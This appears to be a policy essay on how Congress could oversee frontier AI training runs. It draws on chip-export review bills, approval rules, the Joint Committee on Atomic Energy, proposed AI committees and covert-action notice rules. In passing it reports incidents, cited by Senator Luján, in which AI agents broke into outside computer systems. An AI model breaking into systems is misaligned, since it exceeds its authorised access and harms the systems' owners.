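In December 2025 Trump announced that he would let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to China, with the US Treasury taking 25%. The H200 was far more powerful than any chip American companies had recently been allowed to sell there. In January the Commerce Department replaced its presumption against such exports with case-by-case review and capped them at half of each chip's American sales. According to Khawam, the cap would still let China buy the equivalent of nearly 900,000 H200s, enough to train models at least as good as the best American ones of the time.

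Representative Brian Mast, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced the *AI OVERWATCH Act* (H.R. 6875) in 2025. It would require the Commerce Department to wait 30 days before licensing exports of advanced chips to China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba or Venezuela under Maduro. If Congress enacted a joint resolution against the export in that time, the department could not issue the licence. The bill uses the Senate fast-track procedure from the 1976 arms-sale rules. It also repeats their weakness in the House, where a resolution gets priority only after the committee releases it.

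The department would have to send the House Foreign Affairs and Senate Banking committees a copy of each licence application, including the number of chips, the final user and any conditions. It would have to certify that enforceable safeguards would keep the chips from helping the buyer's military or intelligence services, that American customers would not face shortages, and that the export would not reduce America's lead in total computing power. The committees would also get the analysis behind each certification, a technical assessment, and any dissenting assessment from the Director of National Intelligence. Legislators reviewing a training run would need similar information about the run's size, who controls it, its safeguards and any disagreements among the government's experts.

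Thirty days gives Congress little time, because the resolution has to become law within that period. The Constitution gives the president ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto it. If he uses them all, both chambers have to pass the resolution within about two and a half weeks and still leave time for each to vote to override a veto.

On 21 January 2026 Mast's committee approved an amended version by 42 votes to 2, with one member voting present. The new text divided chips into two classes by a score for processing power. Chips like the H200, which scores about 15,800, would go through notice and review, with the wait extended to 60 days in the summer recess. The department would have to refuse every licence for chips scoring 21,000 or more, such as Nvidia's Blackwell line, with no vote in Congress and no emergency waiver.

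The drafters expected Nvidia to design chips just under the limit, as it had with an earlier chip for China, so they banned any data-centre chip first marketed after 1 January 2026 that reached much lower limits. A compute threshold for training would invite the same behaviour. A developer could plan a run slightly below 10^26 operations or divide the work into several runs, and a law would need a similar rule to catch either tactic.

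### Objections and replies

Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* reported that David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, shared a post on X saying the bill would limit the president's power over chip exports and handicap him in dealing with China. Sacks added, "Correct". The objection is partly about policy, since Sacks believed that China would build better chips of its own if it could not buy American ones. It is also about who should decide, because a president who can offer or withhold chips can bargain with them.

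Mast replied that the bill supported Trump's own limits on the best chips, and that Sacks was free to advise the president to sell H200s while Mast advised the opposite. Khawam sides with Congress on the constitutional point. The Constitution gives Congress power over foreign commerce, and presidents control exports only because Congress has let them, through four major laws since 1949. *Chadha* does not bar a joint resolution, and courts have never struck down the arms-sale procedure in its present form.

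The same defence would work for AI training inside the United States, though it would rest on Congress's power over commerce between the states. The foreign policy objection would be weaker, because presidents do not ordinarily bargain with other governments over domestic training runs.

Representative Darrell Issa, a Republican who voted present, said the bill "begins to put us into the position of being a regulator" and that Congress was not a good one. He wanted the review to happen when a company applied for a licence, not at the end of the process, so that it would not hold up production. That timing would be sensible for AI training too. Developers plan frontier runs long before they start, so legislators could begin their review when a company reserves the chips rather than when the chips are ready and idle.

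Meeks, by contrast, would have preferred to ban H200 sales outright, but he accepted the review because it would at least delay them. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that favours a hard line on China, backed the bill because it would subject chip exports to the review process used for arms sales since 1976. That process has never blocked a sale, so the precedent supports the bill more as a source of public scrutiny than as a way to control exports.

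The fight also showed how much pressure a small committee can face. During a two-day campaign shortly before the vote, about a dozen conservative influencers posted similar attacks on the bill, and two of them made the same typing error. Mast blamed Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who opposed the bill, but nobody has shown that the company paid for the posts. The committee still voted overwhelmingly for the bill. A vote on one developer's training run could be harder to protect from such pressure, because the company would have more at stake and members would have less time.

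### What happened to the 30-day review

The Senate version of the bill left out the clause that would have let Congress block a licence by joint resolution. Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, introduced the U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), S. 4456, in April 2026. It kept the certificates, the 30- or 60-day wait and the ban on the most powerful chips. FDD Action summarised it as a bill requiring certification and notice. Congress could still pass an ordinary law to block a licence during the wait, but opponents in the Senate could delay that law until 60 members voted to end debate.

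Mast tried to attach his version to the annual defence bill in June. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) kept the 30-day wait and the joint resolution but left out the fast-track rules, without which the deadline would be very hard to meet. It also barred a resolution's public text from including anything in the application except the type and number of chips and the final user. A law on training runs could include a similar limit, so that Congress could publicly forbid a run while naming only the developer and the amount of compute.

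The version that entered the Senate's defence bill in July may be even weaker. *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026), a summary by the sponsor, Senator Jim Banks, lists an 18-month ban on exporting the best chips and a duty to certify to Congress before licensing lesser ones. It does not mention a 30-day wait or a vote, and it describes the ban as an extension of Trump's existing policy.

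Supporters had reason to fear that negotiators would remove even this. A year earlier the Senate had passed Banks's GAIN AI Act, which would have given American customers priority in buying advanced chips, but it was left out of the final defence bill after lobbying by Nvidia and the White House. The new bill's prospects improved in November 2026, when a scandal over Huang's relationship with a suspected Chinese spy turned more members against Nvidia. By then the White House had contributed provisions on China's use of American chips in overseas data centres, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026), though the administration had not endorsed the bill.

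Objections from the industry side continued in Tiahrt's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), which urged Congress to protect American technology without harming the AI chip industry and to keep such additions out of the defence bill.

On 4 December Maggie Eastland reported in Business Standard that negotiators had agreed to include the bill in the final defence package with minimal changes. The last agreement they needed was from Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee. Scott could have stopped the bill by withholding his consent, although no statute gave him a veto.

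The package was still unpublished at that point, so the outcome for the 30-day review was not yet public, but a strong version seemed unlikely. Eastland's report describes a ban of at least 18 months on selling Blackwell-class chips to China, which Trump had repeatedly said he supported, and does not mention a waiting period or a vote in Congress. If the final law matches Banks's summary, Congress will have written the president's current policy into law for a year and a half and given itself the right to be notified of other chip sales.

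The executive branch has moved closer to controlling training than Congress has. According to Eastland, the Commerce Department issued a rule in November that took a first step towards blocking Chinese firms' access to clusters capable of training advanced models. The rule did not need a vote in Congress.

### Blocking a run and approving one

Two-thirds of each chamber, at full attendance, is 290 representatives and 67 senators. By Lau and colleagues' count, the incoming Democratic majority will have at least 259 representatives and 56 senators. To block a decision that Trump supports, it would need up to 31 more votes in the House and 11 in the Senate, or roughly a sixth of House Republicans and a quarter of Republican senators. Thirty-four senators who side with the president are enough to save any training run, even if the other 501 members of Congress all want to stop it.

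Requiring a joint resolution of approval reverses the default, so the law forbids a large training run until both chambers vote to permit it and the president signs. Either chamber can then stop a run by voting no or not voting, and no court could object, because the chamber is only declining to make a law.

| | Joint resolution of disapproval | Joint resolution of approval |
|---|---|---|
| Congress does nothing | The run goes ahead | The run stays forbidden |
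| Votes to stop a run that the president supports | 290 in the House and 67 in the Senate | A majority in either chamber, or no vote |
| Votes to allow a run that the president supports | None | A majority in both chambers |
| The president opposes the run | His agency can refuse the licence | His veto stops it unless 290 and 67 override |

An approval rule would require the consent of the House, the Senate and the president for a training run. It could also give a committee something close to a lawful veto, because nothing in the Constitution obliges a committee to send a resolution to the full chamber. Under ordinary procedure, a hostile chair could refuse to advance a resolution approving a run, and 41 senators could block it by refusing to end debate. Developers would surely press for fast-track rules that guaranteed a vote, which would reduce the committee's power to giving advice.

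Congress has used approval rules for dangerous technology before. American law normally requires a country that buys American nuclear technology to accept international inspection of all its nuclear activities. India would not, so its 2008 nuclear agreement with the United States needed Congress's approval. President Bush submitted it on 10 September. Both chambers approved it within three weeks, the House by 298 to 117 and the Senate by 86 to 13, during a financial crisis and just before an election. Congress can evidently act quickly on a single important case when its leaders want to.

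The drawback of an approval rule is that a chamber stops a run whenever it fails to act, even if it has no view on the run or is fighting with the president over something else. Its leaders could also withhold approval of a harmless run until they were promised a data centre in a district they favoured. People who think the next frontier model may be catastrophic will accept these risks more readily than people who think the main danger is falling behind China, and this difference explains most of the disagreement over which default to choose.

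The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938), which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025, contains a narrower approval rule. The bill would bar companies from deploying advanced AI systems unless they took part in a federal testing programme, and it defines those systems by a compute threshold of 10^26 operations. The energy secretary could propose a different definition, but it would take effect only if Congress approved it. An administration therefore could not act alone to raise the threshold to exempt a favoured company, or to lower it when better training methods let smaller runs produce dangerous models. Because Congress would approve changes to the definition rather than individual training runs, it would vote rarely and on a general rule.

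A bill from Senator Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, S. 5493 in the Senate and H.R. 10538 in the House, would go further by writing a ban and a pause on AI work directly into law, so that the work stayed forbidden without anyone having to object to a particular run. Under any such law, if only a new Act could lift the pause, either chamber could keep it in place by refusing to pass one. If an official could lift it by finding that AI had become safe enough, the executive would decide, and Congress would again need two-thirds of both chambers to overrule that decision.

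Bans of this kind can outlast the reasons for them. In 1998 Congress, alarmed about American satellite technology reaching China, moved all commercial satellites onto the strict list of military exports. American manufacturers complained for years that they were losing customers to European rivals, but Congress did not let the president relax the rule until a defence law signed in January 2013. Khawam prefers notice and review for the best chips partly because a procedure, unlike a ban, can adapt to new circumstances. But he concedes that review works only if the executive accepts it as legitimate.

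### Getting a power back

The Supreme Court discussed the same need for a veto-proof majority in February 2026, in *Learning Resources v. Trump*. Trump had used a 1977 law on economic emergencies to impose tariffs on most of the world, and the court held by six votes to three that the law did not authorise tariffs. Chief Justice John Roberts noted that, on the government's reading, the president could gain the power by declaring an emergency, and Congress could then restrain him only with a majority large enough to override his veto. Congress's 1976 law on national emergencies had originally let it end an emergency by concurrent resolution, which the president cannot veto, but Congress switched to a joint resolution after *Chadha*.

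Justice Neil Gorsuch developed the point in a separate opinion. Congress can hand over a power by simple majority, since a president will gladly sign the bill. To take the power back, Congress must normally pass another bill, which the president has a strong reason to veto. Gorsuch acknowledged that Congress can pressure a president in other ways, including through its control of spending, but he thought a lost power very hard to recover. He therefore argued that courts should read unclear grants of power narrowly. Such a reading would not help Congress if it clearly gave the president control of AI training and later regretted it.

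The president does not yet have a statutory power to license training runs, so Congress can still choose the terms on which to grant it. Congress could create a licensing agency and rely on joint resolutions of disapproval to supervise it, but the president would then effectively control the licences from the start. Or it could let the agency's authority to grant licences expire every two years while keeping the ban on unlicensed runs in force. The president would then need Congress to renew that authority, and either chamber could refuse by not acting. If the whole law expired instead, developers would be free to train without a licence.

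Trump would have to sign a law with such terms, or 290 representatives and 67 senators would have to pass it over his veto.

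## The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy and the AI committee proposed in 2026

The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which existed from 1946 to 1977, came closer than any other committee of Congress to sharing control of a dangerous technology with the executive. Its 18 members could see nuclear secrets that their colleagues could not, and they wrote nearly all nuclear law. They mostly used this influence to get more bombs, submarines and reactors built. In 2026 several Democratic senators proposed a committee on AI with much weaker powers.

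### How the committee got its power

Congress barely supervised the wartime project to build the atomic bomb. Officials hid its cost in the budgets of several agencies, and the four chairs of the House and Senate committees on appropriations and military affairs approved the money privately. After the war, the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* put nuclear materials and research under a civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission. One stated aim of the Act was to keep Congress "currently informed" so that it could pass further laws. Many members disliked giving five commissioners so much power. According to the Congressional Research Service's *9/11 Commission Recommendations* (2004), this unease may explain why they accepted such a strong committee to oversee the agency.

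The Act gave the committee nine members from each chamber and allowed no party more than five of each nine. The committee decided every question by a simple majority of the 18, so neither chamber's members could block the other's. Party leaders usually chose senior members, including some from the committees on armed services and foreign relations. Seats had no time limit and did not count against a member's other committee assignments, so few members gave them up.

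The law required the Atomic Energy Commission to keep the joint committee "fully and currently informed" about its activities. In 1954 Congress extended this duty to the Defense Department's nuclear work and let the committee classify its own documents. Other legislators did not receive the same information. Senator Stuart Symington served on the Armed Services Committee for 18 years but learned how many atomic weapons the military had, and where it kept them, only after he joined the joint committee in 1971.

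Every bill that was mainly about atomic energy went to the joint committee, which wrote one text for both chambers. Normally a House committee and a Senate committee write separate versions of a bill, and negotiators from the two chambers settle the differences. Between 1958 and 1977 only four of the annual bills authorising the commission's work needed such negotiations, and the negotiators then came from the joint committee too. The joint committee's one serious rival inside Congress was the House Appropriations Committee, which controlled the money and reportedly saw the joint committee as an "irresponsible newcomer".

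The Joint Committee also had about 20 staff of its own, when the law limited most committees to four professionals and six clerks. It could set their salaries as it liked and borrow experts from the agency it oversaw.

### Thirty days before the committee

From 1951, the Atomic Energy Commission had to submit certain decisions to the Joint Committee and wait, usually for 30 days on which Congress was in session, before acting on them. This rule first applied to sharing nuclear secrets with other countries, and later rules covered declassifying information, cooperation agreements and long-term electricity contracts.

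The Congressional Research Service describes these rules as legislative vetoes because they were meant to give the committee a chance to block the decision. But most were report-and-wait rules, which the *Chadha* ruling allows, so Congress could write much the same rule for large AI training runs.

In practice the agency rarely challenged the committee, which had many other ways to put pressure on it. From 1955 the committee wrote an annual bill authorising part of the agency's work, and by 1963 the bill covered all of it. The committee's senators also held the hearings on people nominated to run the agency. Before John McCone became the agency's chair in 1958, he had to assure them that he shared their view of how to run it. He later sided with the committee even against the president's budget policy.

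The committee was less effective when its members disagreed. In 1954 the Eisenhower administration wanted the Atomic Energy Commission to sign a long-term contract with a private power company, known as Dixon-Yates after the two executives behind it. Democrats saw the contract as an attack on public power. The committee's Republican majority waived the waiting period that November, just after the party lost control of Congress in the midterm elections. In January the new Democratic majority voted to revoke the waiver and urged the agency to cancel the contract, but the agency had already signed it. Eisenhower dropped the contract that summer, after the city of Memphis decided to build its own power plant.

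A committee reviewing AI training could face the same problem. If it could shorten a waiting period, a majority friendly to the president could let a training run start before opponents took over, and a vote held after the model existed would be of little use.

The chair of the Atomic Energy Commission could also resist the committee, though doing so could damage the chair's career. Lewis Strauss, who took the post in 1953, withheld information from the committee on the grounds that his advice to the president was confidential. This infuriated Senator Clinton Anderson, one of the committee's leaders. Strauss declined a second term in 1958, and the next year Anderson led a successful campaign against his confirmation as commerce secretary. In 1973 a new chair, Dixy Lee Ray, reorganised the agency's staff without seeking the committee's consent, as the committee had always expected chairs to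 do. Some members objected, but she got her way because others admired her for it.

### The hydrogen bomb

The committee's most famous intervention came after the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. Scientists and officials in Washington argued over whether to build a hydrogen bomb, which could be hundreds of times more powerful than the bomb dropped on Hiroshima. In October a panel of scientific advisers led by Robert Oppenheimer unanimously recommended against an all-out effort, and three of the five members of the Atomic Energy Commission agreed.

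The joint committee's chair, Senator Brien McMahon, pressed President Truman to build the hydrogen bomb, arguing that disaster was all but certain if the Soviet Union got it first. William Borden, the committee's staff director, held similar views and helped prepare McMahon's case. In January 1950 Truman ordered the work to go ahead, and the United States tested its first hydrogen device in November 1952.

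In 1962, one scholar listed the decision among the committee's achievements. That probably gives the committee too much credit, since military leaders also wanted the bomb and Truman's advisers had come to support it. But the committee's leaders did work to overrule the agency's experts, who had recommended restraint.

The Joint Committee took the same side in most other disputes. Supporters credited it with saving the first nuclear submarine, the *Nautilus*, from hostile admirals, and from 1955 it pushed the agency to develop civilian reactors faster. It could be stricter about sharing secrets with foreign governments, but that concerned who would have nuclear technology rather than how much would exist.

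Harold Green and Alan Rosenthal studied the committee in 1961 and published *Government of the Atom* in 1963. They thought its "positive sense of mission" set it apart more than its unusual structure did. Nearly all its members believed in nuclear power and wanted more of it.

Geography probably helped. Of the 37 people who served on the committee between 1947 and 1960, 15 came from the Mountain and Pacific states, where only about one American in seven lived, although Green and Rosenthal, whose figures these are, found the membership regionally balanced. Those two regions had the Los Alamos laboratory, the plutonium works at Hanford, the Nevada test site and most of the uranium mines. A committee on AI could easily attract members whose districts have data centres or AI companies.

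Opponents of AI regulation now make McMahon's argument about China. Legislators who receive secret briefings on a rival's progress may conclude that the next training run is urgent. Sharing control of AI with a committee would make it harder for a president to build a dangerous model alone, but it would not necessarily make anyone more cautious.

### Two leaks

The committee twice failed embarrassingly to keep secrets about the hydrogen bomb. On 1 November 1949, while the debate over the bomb was still secret, committee member Senator Edwin Johnson of Colorado argued on television that scientists could not be trusted with secrets. To make his point, he revealed that the United States was trying to build a bomb a thousand times more powerful than the first atomic bombs. A newspaper reported the remark about two weeks later. Truman was furious, though the leak gave the public its first chance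 to discuss the weapon.

The second failure began with the committee's staff. Borden's office had written a secret history of the hydrogen bomb programme, partly to show that opponents had delayed it, and sent an extract to the physicist John Wheeler to check. In January 1953 Wheeler lost the extract, which discussed how the bomb worked, on an overnight train to Washington. Investigators searched the train but never found the papers. President Eisenhower reprimanded the members of the Atomic Energy Commission, although their agency had not written the history or lost the extract.

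Borden left the committee a few months later. In November 1953 he wrote to the FBI that Oppenheimer was probably a Soviet agent, which set off the hearing that cost Oppenheimer his security clearance. Borden had formed his suspicions while reading secret files as a committee employee. Expert staff can pursue their own campaigns, and members with many other duties may not notice.

Even so, two known lapses of this kind in 30 years is not a terrible record for a body that handled such secrets constantly. The worst leak of the period came from inside the weapons programme, when Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave the Soviet Union detailed information on the design of the atomic bomb. AI companies likewise have many more people who could leak a model's design than an 18-member committee would. The committee would still be another target for spies, and its staff could put secrets at risk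 even if every member kept quiet, as can the staff of the intelligence committees.

### Why Congress abolished it

By the early 1970s, utilities were running commercial reactors across the country, and people living nearby wanted to know whether the reactors were safe. The Atomic Energy Commission was responsible for both promoting and regulating nuclear power, which critics considered a conflict of interest. In 1974 Congress split the agency in two, giving safety to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission and research to another body.

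The joint committee had the same conflict. Symington said he was shocked by how close it was to the Atomic Energy Commission and the Pentagon, and especially by the influence of Admiral Hyman Rickover, who ran the Navy's nuclear programme. In 1976 the campaign group Common Cause called the committee a "huckster for the nuclear power industry". Other critics accused it of neglecting the spread of nuclear weapons to more countries. Some of its members had begun to doubt its purpose, and other committees were taking over parts of its work. Congress abolished it in August 1977.

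In the committee's defense, its members understood the subject, and it could get a bill through both chambers with hardly an amendment. It also got more information out of the executive than most committees do. The charge that it promoted nuclear power is not entirely fair, because Congress itself had wanted nuclear power developed and had given the Atomic Energy Commission that task. In 2004 the commission that investigated the September 11 attacks suggested a similar joint committee for intelligence, but Congress did not create one.

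The critics had the stronger argument on safety, though. Because of the joint committee's monopoly, members who distrusted nuclear power could not take the matter to another committee, and they often lacked the information to argue their case. The 1977 law, published by GovInfo, kept the duty to inform Congress "fully and currently" but extended it to every committee with jurisdiction over the new agencies. This gives sceptics a better chance of hearing about a problem, but it also means more people have to keep the secrets.

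### What senators proposed for AI

On 8 September 2026, an Anthropic researcher resigned, warning that AI could destroy humanity. The next day, Senator Ruben Gallego of Arizona asked the Senate's leaders to set up a bipartisan select committee on AI in the next Congress. A select committee is one that a chamber creates for a particular subject, often temporarily. According to Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat* (2026), House Democrats were considering a select committee of their own that week, and earlier working groups on AI had produced little beyond basic proposals and road maps.

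Senator Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico made a fuller request on 24 September. His committee would hold hearings, recommend policy and coordinate the Senate's work on AI, and would "complement, not displace" the existing committees (Keith, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*, MeriTalk, 2026). Luján cited incidents in which AI agents had broken into outside computer systems, but warned colleagues not to assume that every prediction about AI would come true. He wrote that AI was advancing faster than Congress's committees and "technical capacity" could evaluate it (Keith, 2026). He did not say in the letter who would sit on the committee or exactly what it would cover.

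Senator John Hickenlooper of Colorado used the contest for the Democratic leadership to push for a committee on AI. In November he wrote to both candidates, Chuck Schumer and Chris Van Hollen, and withheld his endorsement while he pressed them for a "day one plan" on AI. He proposed a select committee to bring the discussion together, according to an Associated Press story carried by WFTV. He also wanted outside evaluation of AI models, which Congress would enact as policy rather than make a power of the committee.

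Van Hollen went further and supported a joint committee of both chambers. But on 1 December, Senate Democrats re-elected Schumer, who has not stated his position, according to Lau and colleagues.

The Center for American Progress' *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* also argues for a panel drawn from both chambers. It focuses on automated AI research, in which AI systems build their successors, and presents the danger as urgent enough for Congress to act decisively. Congress can give such a panel real legislative power. In 2011 it created a joint select committee on the budget deficit and guaranteed a vote in both chambers, without amendments, on any plan supported by a majority of the committee's 12 members. The members came equally from the two parties and never agreed on a plan.

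Zoë Baird, a fellow at the same think tank, preferred a temporary commission that would include former officials, independent experts and people from AI companies as well as legislators. *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue* (Baird, 2026) gave the commission six months to produce a first report. In the meantime, she wanted Congress to require government safety reviews and independent reviewers inside the companies. The commission would advise on rules but not enforce them.

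Press accounts of the senators' proposals mention no power to block a training run or make it wait for approval. The proposals would mostly help Congress understand AI and agree on a law, which is a sensible aim because Congress has not yet passed one on frontier models.

### Why existing committees resist

Leaders of existing committees have shown little enthusiasm for even these modest plans. Senator Ron Wyden, the incoming chair of the Finance Committee, wanted to know what a new panel would cover. Bernie Sanders, who expects to chair the committee on health and labour, did not immediately endorse the idea, though he called Congress "way, way, way behind" on AI. Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee until January, said that taking AI away from his committee and others "makes no sense". In the House, incoming leaders were lobbying against a new panel.

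The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy met similar resistance. In 1945 the Senate voted for a joint committee to study atomic energy, but President Truman's allies in the House let the idea die because they preferred to leave the subject with committees that Democrats already controlled. A much larger law created the joint committee in 1946.

Atomic energy was a new subject, with one government agency and almost no private industry. By contrast, Luján's list of fields that AI affects ranges from national security and biotechnology to financial markets and employment. A committee that handled all bills on AI would take over much of Congress's work. A committee could perhaps handle all bills on the much narrower subject of frontier training runs and leave the uses of AI to other committees.

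The Democrats could create a new committee in January without Trump's consent, because each chamber sets up its own committees by resolution and the two can set up a joint committee by concurrent resolution. Either resolution would pass easily in the House, but 41 senators could block it in the Senate. Either committee could receive subpoena power and use it to question AI companies.

A resolution cannot give the AI committee the powers that made its atomic predecessor strong. Congress could require companies to report every large training run, or to wait 30 days before starting one, only by passing a law, which Trump could veto. The atomic committee also dealt with an agency that depended on Congress for money, whereas AI companies do not.

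House members have formed one other body in the meantime, the AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. According to Lau and colleagues, members of both parties launched it in November, with more than two dozen members. It plans to respond quickly when AI systems malfunction, using members' contacts in industry and the intelligence agencies. Because a caucus is a voluntary group of legislators, companies can refuse to give it information.

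### Who would explain the training run

A committee on AI would need staff who could read a developer's test results and tell whether the tests were any good. Congress once had an office for such questions, the Office of Technology Assessment, which began work in 1974 and studied subjects from acid rain to the accuracy of lie detectors. It had roughly 140 permanent staff in its last years. A board of six senators and six representatives, split equally between the parties, supervised it.

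The new Republican majority under Speaker Newt Gingrich cut off the Office of Technology Assessment's funding in 1995. Republicans argued that its reports took too long and duplicated work done elsewhere. Moran (2026), in *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI*, saw the closure as favouring ignorance and deference to private industry. He writes for the Revolving Door Project, a left-leaning watchdog, and wants Congress to rebuild the office. The Government Accountability Office, which audits for Congress, filled part of the gap in 2019 by setting up a team that publishes assessments of new technologies, including AI.

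The complaint about speed matters for training runs. A report that takes a year could help Congress set a compute threshold or decide which tests to require, but it could not help a committee judge a run that starts next month. To judge such a run, the committee would need people who already knew the company's previous models and could work on the new one from the planning stage.

AI companies pay experts much more than Congress does, so the freedom to set salaries, which the atomic committee had, would help. The right to borrow experts from agencies would also help, although the main federal office for testing AI models is short of resources.

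Congress also lacks a dependable right to information on AI. On 14 September Schumer, the Senate minority leader, demanded a classified briefing for all senators on the testing of frontier models and on Chinese access to chips, according to The Straits Times' *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act* (2026). He had to ask in public, whereas the leaders of the atomic committee could have cited a statutory right to the information.

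The companies are ready to fill the gap themselves. According to a 2026 count that Moran cites, six of the largest technology firms together employ one lobbyist for every 1.5 members of Congress, which comes to about 350 lobbyists. In 2023, Schumer, then Senate majority leader, held nine closed forums on AI where executives spoke to senators without the press or public present. In *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, Hickok and Rotenberg (2026) complained that the resulting report stressed new funding and included little about safeguards. They partly blamed the secrecy for the failure of later bills, though Schumer blamed Republicans for abandoning the negotiations.

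More expertise alone would not stop a committee from coming to serve the industry it supervises. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy had the best technical staff in Congress, but most of its experts came from, or worked with, the small nuclear community it oversaw. The former Office of Technology Assessment, which had no part in running programmes and answered equally to both parties, is a better model for an office that advises on whether a training run is safe.

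### Money and shares

Campaign money is a more obvious danger today than it was for the atomic committee in its early years, when the government owned most of the industry. Leading the Future, a political group backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, started in 2025 with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour light regulation of AI. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a rival group that supports candidates who want stronger rules.

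AI companies therefore want different things from Congress, so one company is less likely to control a whole committee. But a committee voting on one company's training run might include members whose campaigns were funded by that company's rivals.

Members' own investments create a more direct conflict. In December 2025 House Democrats announced a panel on AI after Speaker Johnson refused to revive a bipartisan task force. MS NOW reported that critics objected to including Josh Gottheimer of New Jersey, a former Microsoft executive who owned millions of dollars in company stock and had received donations from its employees and political fund. He had also introduced a bill to let financial firms test AI products under looser rules. Gottheimer said that an independent manager controlled his investments. That reduces the risk that he would trade on what he learned, but he would still know that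 he owned Microsoft shares, and a vote on an OpenAI training run could affect their value because Microsoft is a major shareholder in OpenAI.

The same critics objected to Zoe Lofgren, whose California district includes part of Silicon Valley and who had worked on a bill for voluntary AI standards. Their case against her is weaker, because legislators are supposed to represent their districts and many of her constituents know a great deal about AI. She is now in line to chair the House science committee and names AI as one of her priorities, according to FedScoop's *House Democrats plot to make Trump’s science cuts ‘more difficult’* (2026).

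An episode in November suggested how donations can enter into political advice. An aide to Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, had built an AI program, largely with Anthropic's own model, to analyse colleagues' posts and draft lines for Jeffries. *Democrats' AI Dilemma* (Mesa, 2026) relays reporting that, after the Anthropic researcher's resignation, the program recommended hearings rather than a bill and advised against echoing the researcher's concerns because the company had donated to Democrats. Jeffries' office said that he had not known about the program and never used its material. The episode is not evidence that Anthropic's money changed his position.

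Congress could bar members of an AI committee from owning shares in AI developers and chip companies, and require them to recuse themselves from decisions on training runs by a donor or a donor's direct competitor. It could also limit how long they serve, which was not done for the atomic committee, where some members stayed for decades while their views of the industry hardened. None of these rules would stop a member from favouring a company out of conviction, as most supporters of nuclear power did. Outsiders eventually challenged the atomic committee over reactor safety because the reactors were in public view, but they would find it harder to challenge a committee that used secret evidence to approve secret training runs.

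## Secret notice of covert action to the Gang of Eight

Before the CIA or another agency starts a covert action, the US president normally has to tell the House and Senate intelligence committees. In exceptional cases, the president can tell only the Gang of Eight, which consists of the four party leaders of the two chambers and the chair and senior minority member of each intelligence committee. These legislators can hear of an operation within hours, but they can't forbid it, and the secrecy around their briefings makes it hard for them even to form an opinion.

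### What the law requires

A covert action is an attempt by the US government to influence political, economic or military conditions abroad while hiding its role. Spying, diplomacy and ordinary military operations don't count. The rules are in section 3093 of title 50 of the U.S. Code, *Presidential approval and reporting of covert actions*.

The president must first sign a finding, a written statement that the action supports identifiable foreign policy objectives and is important to national security. In an emergency he can decide before the finding is written, but someone must record the decision at the time, and the written finding must follow within 48 hours. A finding cannot approve something that has already happened or authorise a breach of the Constitution or a statute. It must list every agency that will play a significant part. Without a finding, no agency may spend money on the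 action.

The president must then report the finding in writing to both intelligence committees, as soon as possible and before the action begins. Agencies must keep the committees "fully and currently informed", the phrase Congress had used for the atomic committee, and hand over documents on request, including the legal basis for the action. If the operation changes significantly, such as by putting lives at risk or costing much more, the president must report again.

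The president can limit notice to the Gang of Eight if he decides that doing so is essential "to meet extraordinary circumstances affecting vital interests of the United States". He must give the eight his reasons in writing. The other committee members are told that a finding exists and given a general description of it. Within 180 days, he must either show them the finding or give the eight a new statement of why he won't, and he can keep renewing that statement. Most training runs would finish well before the first 180 days ended.

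If the president tells nobody beforehand, he has to inform both full committees "in a timely fashion" and explain the delay. The section sets no specific deadline and no penalty.

These rules require notice to Congress but not its consent. A neighbouring section of the U.S. Code, *General congressional oversight provisions* (2015), states that the committees' approval is not a condition for starting an intelligence activity. Republican Senator Howard Baker pushed for this provision in 1980, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Sensitive Covert Action Notifications*. The *Chadha* ruling three years later would have made a binding committee veto invalid anyway.

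Legislators do have some influence over covert action through funding. A covert action usually starts with money from a CIA reserve that Congress refills each year, so a president doesn't need a vote to begin an operation but may need one to continue it. Legislators notified of a privately funded training run would not have this influence.

### From Chile to the Gang of Eight

Until 1974, presidents told Congress about covert action when it suited them. In 1970 President Nixon ordered the CIA to keep Salvador Allende, a Marxist, from becoming president of Chile, first through propaganda and political pressure, then by arranging a military coup. Snider's *The Agency and the Hill*, a history the CIA published in 2008, found no sign in the agency's records that it had told its overseers in Congress about either effort. Snider had been general counsel of the Senate Intelligence Committee and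 later the CIA's inspector general.

In 1974 the CIA's director described some of these activities at a closed House hearing. Representative Michael Harrington used his right to read the transcript and told the press its contents. That December, amid the uproar, Congress passed the Hughes-Ryan amendment, which required the president to approve each covert action personally and to give "timely notice" to the appropriate committees. Six committees qualified at first. The number rose to eight once each chamber had set up an intelligence committee, and the CIA considered notifying that many unworkable.

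The hostage crisis in Iran gave Congress a reason to cut the number of members who had to be told about covert action. After Iranian students seized the US embassy in Tehran in November 1979, the CIA smuggled out six Americans who had taken refuge with Canadian diplomats. It also helped prepare the failed military raid of April 1980 to free the rest. President Carter told no committee about either operation until it was over. Birch Bayh, who chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, took this as a sign of distrust and suggested that presidents could tell a smaller group, "so at least somebody in the oversight mechanism" would know.

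The Intelligence Oversight Act of 1980 followed his suggestion. It required notice only to the two intelligence committees and let the president restrict it further to the Gang of Eight. The Act's sponsors expected the eight to decide when to inform the full committees. According to the Congressional Research Service, the committees appear to have no written rules for this, and legislators who took part said any procedures came from the executive branch.

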